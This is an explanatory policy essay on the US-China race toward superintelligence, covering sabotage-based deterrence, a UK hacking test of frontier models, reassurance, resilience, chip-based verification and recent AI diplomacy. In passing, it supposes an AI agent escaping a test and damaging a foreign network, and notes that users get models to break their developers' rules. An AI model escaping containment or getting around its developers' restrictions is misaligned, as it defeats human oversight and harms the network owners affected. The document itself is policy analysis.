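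The problem has probably become harder since 2025, because companies do important work with models that outsiders cannot use. Tests of unreleased models revealed the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. A foreign government that judged American AI by the products on sale would not have known that models could find such weaknesses until the companies disclosed it.

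China may nevertheless be able to see more of its rival's AI work than the United States can. Arnold describes security at American laboratories as shockingly lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state that watches its own people much more thoroughly. On the other hand, many Chinese companies publish their models. Better security at American companies would protect their secrets but make it harder for China to tell an ordinary product from a bid for dominance. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might therefore advise against the highest level of cybersecurity. Few American officials are likely to welcome that advice, since weaker security would also let China steal the models.

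### Would the sabotage work?

Today's leading AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. They need billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. A country could eventually protect itself, but the effort would slow its AI programme.

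The critics doubt that damage to these targets would end a project. Developers can restore earlier versions of a model, rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. According to MIRI, even the Stuxnet virus probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese teams have often secretly sabotaged each other's AI. This slowed both projects, but in what he calls a limited sample, he had not yet seen even unrestricted cyberwarfare or military strikes stop one. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

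A delay might still be enough in some cases. Sabotage that delays a project by eight months removes a six-month lead, provided that the victim does not do the same to its attacker. A comment defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article similarly argues that the threat to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, so stealing the rival's model could serve the same purpose as damaging it. Delaney suggests that even a false claim to have tampered with a model might make its owner afraid to use it for military purposes.

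To deter a bid, however, sabotage has to do more than reduce a lead. It has to make bidding look worse than restraint. Suppose a government values restraint at 50 and sole possession of superintelligence at 100. If sabotage stops its project, it ends up with 40, because it has wasted time and money. If s is the chance that sabotage succeeds, a bid is worth

100 × (1 − s) + 40 × s.

This is less than 50 only if s is above 83 per cent. Other assumptions change the threshold.

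| Change to the example | Chance of success needed to deter a bid |
|---|---|
| No change | More than 83% |
| Superintelligence is worth 1,000, not 100 | More than 99% |
| A failed bid is worth 50, the same as restraint | Even 100% is not enough |
| A failed bid also brings wider attacks, so it is worth 0 | More than 50% |
| Restraint is worth 70, not 50 | More than 50% |

The second row illustrates the argument of a LessWrong essay, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, that a potentially infinite prize can destabilise deterrence. The third illustrates an objection by Rehman and his colleagues that a state has little to lose by defying a threat of sabotage if obeying it would also mean losing the programme. The fourth shows why Abecassis fears that MAIM would have to rely on wider attacks, which would strengthen the threat but also make a general war more likely.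 Governments often dislike risk more than this calculation assumes, so a lower chance of success might deter some of them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that can't be dissuaded from its bid. If its rivals made their strongest threats against the riskiest methods, such as fully automated research, the state might choose safer ones. It would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. And if it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would know its intentions. These are real benefits, but the last would come when deterrence had failed and its rivals had to choose between a larger attack and submission.

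### The December 2026 hacking test

New evidence makes the cyber part of the threat more plausible. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). A model had first beaten AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only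 in April 2026.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. But the test conditions favoured the attacker, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. Breaking into a company's network is also much easier than stopping its AI programme for months, since the victim can repair the damage and start again.

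The test also suggests a problem for MAIM that its critics did not emphasise in 2025. The country that is behind most needs a threat of sabotage, but the country that is ahead has the best AI for attacking networks and probably for defending them. In the test, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and its successors always did. If a lead of one generation matters that much, a Chinese cyber threat that is effective today could stop working just as an American project approached superintelligence. China would then have to act early, when it knew less about the project, or rely on physical attacks, which are more likely to start a war.

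### Would anyone believe the threat?

China could threaten to attack American data centres, but the United States could threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might fear nuclear war more than possible American domination, and American leaders, expecting this, might treat the threat as a bluff. Delaney also points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

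Another obstacle is that most governments regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as an outrage. For MAIM to work, they would have to start seeing some training runs as something like an act of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to happen as officials come to understand the technology. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, they say, but people got used to it. Intelligence services need little persuading to spy on a rival's AI projects, and military hackers routinely prepare attacks on foreign computer systems. A state could also make its threat believable gradually, starting with minor sabotage and showing at each step that it was prepared to go further.

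Jacob Stokes's call to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres suggests that attitudes in Washington are starting to change, though preparing for an attack falls far short of deciding to launch one.

Even with the ladder, the threats a rival would find easiest to believe are of attacks, such as espionage and minor cyber operations, that would do the least to stop a determined state. The attacks most likely to stop it could start a nuclear war, so threats to carry them out are the hardest to believe. If both countries used attacks between these extremes, they might sabotage each other constantly at a low level, as in Root's model, without either giving up its programme.

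### What would a country get for holding back?

A threat deters only if the target expects to be safe when it complies. If China thought the United States would sabotage its AI even if it stopped, or would use a pause to pull further ahead, it would have no reason to stop. In the example above, raising the value of restraint from 50 to 70 lowers the success rate at which sabotage deters from 83 to 50 per cent, so reassurance can strengthen deterrence as much as a more frightening threat.

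Delaney thinks the United States and China might find a bargain. If China feared superintelligence enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown. The United States would be much more likely to retaliate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself. But each side would worry that the other might secretly race ahead, and without good verification each would feel pressure to cheat first.

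Reassuring a rival about what happens after one side wins would be harder still, because nobody could make the winner keep its promises. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a version without that rule. He doubts that Washington would want to limit itself this way, and China would have to trust an AI that its rival had built.

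Hendrycks and Khoja believe that the threat of sabotage would itself lead to cooperation. Wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt without a means of detecting and stopping violations, and the ability to disable each other's projects would provide one. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as temporary, lasting some years until states could move to something more stable. The prospect of cooperation is the best argument for MAIM, since threats have sometimes brought countries to negotiate when goodwill could not.

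Deterrence by threat of sabotage depends on both countries staying vulnerable while they negotiate. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent them from attacking. This gives countries a reason to make a sudden dash for superintelligence. A country that preferred not to gamble could still threaten massive retaliation and protect its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

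Companies are already deciding where and how to build data centres, so how well to protect them is a practical question now. Hendrycks and his co-authors would leave data centres exposed enough for a rival to disable them. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry harder to cripple, and Mazarr would combine that with promises not to attack. If both countries protected their data centres, each would have less to fear from sabotage and less reason to strike first in a crisis, but neither could rely on sabotage to stop the other from reaching superintelligence.

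## What would make the race less likely to end in war?

Countries can lower the risk of war, however powerful AGI turns out to be, by making their AI industries harder to cripple and getting better at identifying attackers. Neither step threatens a rival or needs its consent. A decisive lead, a promise of restraint or a treaty might achieve more, but each is most likely to fail when one country seems about to pull ahead. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents, but neither has agreed to limit how powerful its AI becomes.

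### Moving fast and keeping a lead

In her essay for Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps wants to shorten the uncertain years before AGI because she thinks they are the most dangerous. She assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would give governments a long time to misjudge each other. She would combine speed with moderate openness. Governments could follow a rival's progress through published test results, the size of its computing clusters and their electricity use, without seeing its code or training data.

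Kreps also expects AGI to calm crises once it arrives. A president considering a blockade could use a model to forecast how the blockade would affect the other country's politics and how its leaders might respond. Rivals would build their own models but could agree on common assumptions, so they would at least be arguing over similar forecasts. She concedes that if leaders treated the forecasts as neutral truth, one error could spread through a chain of decisions.

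Kreps's case depends on how much danger speed itself adds. If uncertainty about AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing a war each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent over 20 years but only 5 per cent over five. But if haste raised the yearly risk to 4 per cent, the five years would be about as dangerous as the 20. Miles Brundage thinks haste adds a great deal of danger because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps wanted AI to advance quickly and openly. Since she wrote, it has advanced quickly but has not become much easier to watch, because companies now make important discoveries with models they have not released.

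Other advocates of speed want only one side to move fast. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes extending the American lead over China, to allow more time to manage risks and to strengthen the American position in negotiations. Leopold Aschenbrenner hopes for a two-year lead for much the same reasons.

A lead large enough to force a rival into a deal is also large enough to frighten it. A growing American lead could raise China's estimate of the chance of American dominance from 0.2 to 0.6, which was enough to make a strike worthwhile in the earlier calculation. A strike would stay unattractive only if the lead also cut the strike's chance of success from 0.3 to below 0.17. A lead might eventually make America that hard to attack, but it would probably look threatening well before then.

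A lead also puts the other side under time pressure. Aarne and Petrie, who study how to verify agreements on AI, expect lagging states to press for guarantees early, while they still have military and economic leverage. American bargaining power might therefore peak just after China had the most reason to act. The leader may also be the one to attack, since Burdette and Demelash thought a state was more likely to strike to protect its own monopoly on AGI than to break a rival's. A lead of a few months avoids most of these problems, but it gives the leader only a few months to be cautious and won't force anyone to accept a deal.

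### Promising not to dominate

The leading country could try to make its lead less frightening. Patell and Guest look at how the United States might convince its rivals that it would never threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy. They call such a threat "trampling". Private assurances are weak evidence because a government that planned to trample its rivals would offer the same assurances.

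Stronger assurances are difficult for two reasons. First, the balance of power would shift. A penalty that would restrain the United States today, such as losing trade or allies, might not restrain it once AI had made it vastly richer and stronger. Second, intentions change. A new president might ignore an old promise, and officials who sincerely opposed domination might come to favor it once they could achieve it.

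The usual way to make a promise believable is to accept a loss along with it, but it matters whether the loss comes up front or only if the promise is broken. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to an America that has no wish to dominate, and 100 to an America that is waiting for its chance, because domination would bring it another 90. The peaceful America would accept an upfront loss of up to 10 to calm China, but the aggressive America would accept the same loss, so China would learn nothing from it. If America instead faces a penalty only for breaking its word, and the penalty is above 90, even the aggressive America does better by keeping the promise.

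Patell and Guest call this second approach "tying hands". The simplest version is a public pledge, which a president couldn't break without losing credibility at home and abroad. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if they gained from it, and foreign governments might no longer be able to do so.

A more drastic version would have a third party hold something valuable in escrow. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest point out that nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be, and that an America strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be strong enough to take the chips back. But it would have to do both at once, which is harder than doing either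 alone. They also suggest depositing historical artefacts, which powerful AI would not make more plentiful.

The most ambitious assurances would make it impossible for a country to dominate others. Developers could train American AI to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or engineers could design "active shields", weapons that fire only in response to aggression. Locks that prevent unauthorised people from firing nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, although they restrain individuals rather than whole governments.

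China would have good reason to doubt such guarantees. Users regularly get AI models to break their developers' rules. China would also need to know that America had no secret models without the restriction, and that nobody could train one later. Even an AI that did only civilian research might discover something with military uses.

These objections assume that China is certain that AI will make America dominant and that America will exploit that dominance. Patell and Guest point out that real governments will have doubts. Suppose China puts an 80 per cent chance on each of three things: that decisive dominance is possible, that America will achieve it if so, and that America would then use it to trample China. The chance of all three is 51 per cent, well above the 33 per cent at which an attack became worthwhile in the earlier example. If reassurance lowers only the last figure to 50 per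 cent, the total falls to 32 per cent and an attack is no longer worthwhile, so assurances can prevent a war without being fully convincing.

Several modest steps could help produce a change of that size. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, telling more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes, and requiring presidents to consult Congress before a first strike. Recent practice has gone the other way, with the Trump administration maintaining that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear plants in 2025. New rules could also backfire, because rivals might take a special law on AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

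Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. Under his plan, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", each country would also improve its intelligence on the other's progress, keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its society to withstand AI-related disasters. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for the commitments to be enough, and treats them as a starting point.

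Mazarr is optimistic because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps. He predicts that AI will excel in some fields years before others, and that factories and laboratories will need time to turn its ideas into power. If so, there would be no single moment at which a country had to attack or submit. He thinks accidents and terrorism are the greater danger, and attacking a rival's data centres would not prevent them. An intelligence explosion would undermine this argument, and Mazarr admits that leaders might behave very differently if they saw a single, profound threshold approaching. He also proposes that each country avoid falling behind, which could keep them racing even if neither wanted to win.

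### Surviving whatever happens

Frelinger and Mueller put less weight on what the rival believes about American intentions. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy would make the American AI industry harder to cripple, develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many options open as possible for later leaders. It would not try to slow the race. Their inspiration is the Cold War measures that made nuclear forces harder to destroy. A country that could survive losing the lead for a while would have less reason to do something desperate to keep it.

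Mueller's earlier essay for the RAND collection sets out a wider menu, with three approaches to preventing attacks on AI projects:

- **Protect and pre-empt.** A country shields, hides or duplicates its data centres, or attacks the weapons that threaten them.
- **Threaten and respond.** It promises to retaliate.
- **Reassure and reward.** It makes peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or being more open about its plans.

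Protection doesn't depend on anyone believing a threat or a promise, because it is already built. But the owner has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. It also works poorly against attacks that cost almost nothing. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that China puts the chance of American dominance at 0.4 and has a cyberattack with only a 5 per cent chance of preventing it. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 × 0.05, or 2, so an attack that costs 1 is still worth trying.

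An attack is less attractive if the victim can identify the attacker. If there were a 20 per cent chance that the United States would trace the attack and retaliate with damage worth 10, the attacker's expected loss would rise to 3 and the attack would no longer be worthwhile. Mueller considers the ability to identify attackers "unequivocally desirable". It also protects innocent countries from retaliation.

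Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter a country that is losing the race. It might gladly accept an exchange in which each side wrecks the other's data centres, since the leader would lose more. Mueller therefore thinks retaliation would have to exceed the original damage, which makes it riskier to carry out and makes the threat harder to believe.

The three approaches can also undermine one another. A country can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Sharing technology reduces suspicion but may give the rival better means of attack. The "pre-empt" part of the first approach is the most dangerous, because a strike that America considered defensive would confirm China's fears.

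Resilience avoids most of these conflicts, since a spare power supply in Virginia does not threaten China. Researchers at RAND add that if damaging AI incidents become common, the countries that cope best with them could gain an advantage in the wider competition. Companies may still resist duplicating their data centres, which takes money and time, and the US government has limited influence over them. A more serious objection is that resilience may not be enough. A country can prepare for power cuts, cyberattacks and new kinds of drone, but spare data centres would not protect it if superintelligence could disarm it.

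### Agreeing on limits

Since every country would have to pay for its own protection, rivals might prefer to limit the danger together. Ordinary arms control would be hard to apply to AI, partly because inspections could expose military and commercial secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that arms control is easier when a technology's military and civilian versions look different, as warships and cargo ships do, or when the technology occupies a small niche, as nuclear power does. AI has neither advantage, which puts it in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control.

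Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making AI-enabled weapons easier to recognise, rather than trying to control AI itself. Governments have made military technology easier to distinguish from civilian technology before. In the 1960s the Americans and Soviets deployed military missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, and the two could be distinguished by satellite. Military AI could similarly run on distinctive chips and isolated networks, carry a digital watermark, and record its reasoning in a form people could check.

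A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set the rules and deny advanced military AI to countries that refused to follow them. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restricted sensitive exports to outsiders such as India, which got an exemption only in 2008. Companies might join out of self-interest. American chemical firms supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. AI companies might likewise accept restrictions to keep selling to governments.

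Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel would work only if the first country to build AGI did not gain the power to eliminate its rivals, no member could hide an advantage for long, and the rules did not expose companies' secrets. The cartel would therefore work best if AGI spread gradually, but an attack is most likely when one country could gain the power to eliminate the others, which is when the cartel would work worst. It also would not slow the development of AGI.

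A limit on development would need better verification. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No one can yet measure what harm an AI model might do by examining it with an instrument. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control and recommend confidence-building measures, which increase openness without setting limits.

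Computer chips offer something physical to inspect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a secure processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could confirm, without revealing the model, that a training run stayed below an agreed size, and it could enforce that limit by blocking larger runs.

Neither country would trust a processor that the other had built alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side build one, with every result passing through both and the chip locking if their outputs differ. The two sides would also test finished chips at random. If they examined one in every thousand, this testing would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 doctored chips, and a more than 99 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 5,000. Random testing is well suited to detecting a secret programme to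 train a leading model, which would need a great many chips. It would be almost useless against a spy who needed to tamper with only one chip to steal a model.

Even with perfect chips, the two countries would want different deals. The leader would prefer to guarantee its rivals' sovereignty, for example by promising not to develop weapons that could defeat their nuclear deterrents, and then continue developing AI. The country behind would prefer to preserve the balance of power through limits on computing power, shared models or a right to veto each other's largest training runs, because it would fear being too weak to object by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared.

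A moratorium on superintelligence would be the strongest form of agreement. It would remove the main motive for a preventive attack, the coming shift in power, and give safety research time to catch up. No other answer deals with both dangers. But it would give each side the greatest reward for cheating, and a limit on computing power would weaken every year as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, then after three years a training run at the limit would achieve what had once taken 27 times as much computing power. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and Patell and Guest report that the necessary hardware might take several years to develop. Anyone who expects AGI sooner would need a cruder agreement, such as counting chips and inspecting large data centres.

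### How far diplomacy has gone

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly partly because of who attended. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi reached an agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries before the new talks. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

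Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The two leading AI powers had held no such talks for two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

*Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), reports that the leaders' summit in Washington that September ended without a formal agreement on AI. But the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". Both names refer to the same subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, explains that Trump dislikes the word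 "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The White House's name is therefore poor evidence that either leader has begun to worry about superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese network, Beijing might mistake the damage for an attack. American officials could call promptly to explain what had happened, although China would need some way to check the explanation.

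At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This agreement goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Voice of America also reported that it appeared in no written statement from the talks.

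Wider efforts have drawn support but few firm commitments. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits. Vaynman and Volpe had roughly this kind of group of states and companies in mind, but the United States, China, Google and Meta are not in it. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Trump's position in Shenzhen makes American support for that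 unlikely.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, leaving nuclear diplomacy with little to build on. Perry World House (2026) nevertheless says the use of AI in nuclear forces may be one of the more promising subjects for agreement. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could remain relevant for years. It would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch but would not affect the race to AGI.

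### Which answers fit together?

Governments don't have to choose only one answer, and most of the proposals above combine several. Some combinations work better than others.

| Combination | Do they support each other? |
|---|---|
| **Lead and restraint** | Mostly not. Racing hard makes promises of restraint less believable, although they matter most when the leader makes them. |
| **Lead and resilience** | Partly. A protected industry is easier to keep ahead, but protection takes money and time from development. |
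| **Lead and agreement** | Mostly not. A lead gives bargaining power, but a cartel needs rivals that are fairly close, and chip controls meant to widen the gap sour the talks. |
| **Restraint and resilience** | Mostly. Spare capacity threatens nobody, unless the promise of restraint depends on leaving data centres exposed. |
| **Restraint and agreement** | Yes. Both need ways to check what a rival's AI can do, and regular talks help each side notice if the other's intentions change. |
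| **Resilience and agreement** | Mostly. A country that can survive some cheating can accept imperfect verification, but hidden data centres are harder to inspect. |

The last conflict, and the easiest to overlook, is that Mueller and Mazarr both list concealment as a way to protect an AI industry, whereas Aarne and Petrie would register the relevant chips and data centres. A country that wanted both protection and a treaty could duplicate and harden its data centres without hiding them, as the superpowers did with their missile silos, which satellites could count.

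Export controls present a more immediate choice. Anyone who wants a long American lead should favour them, and Amodei counts on them to make time for safety. But according to Brookings, the two governments still have to settle how the controls relate to their new dialogue. If Washington refused to discuss them, Beijing might conclude that the talks were meant to keep China behind. If Washington relaxed them in exchange for inspections, it would give up part of its lead but learn more about what China was building.
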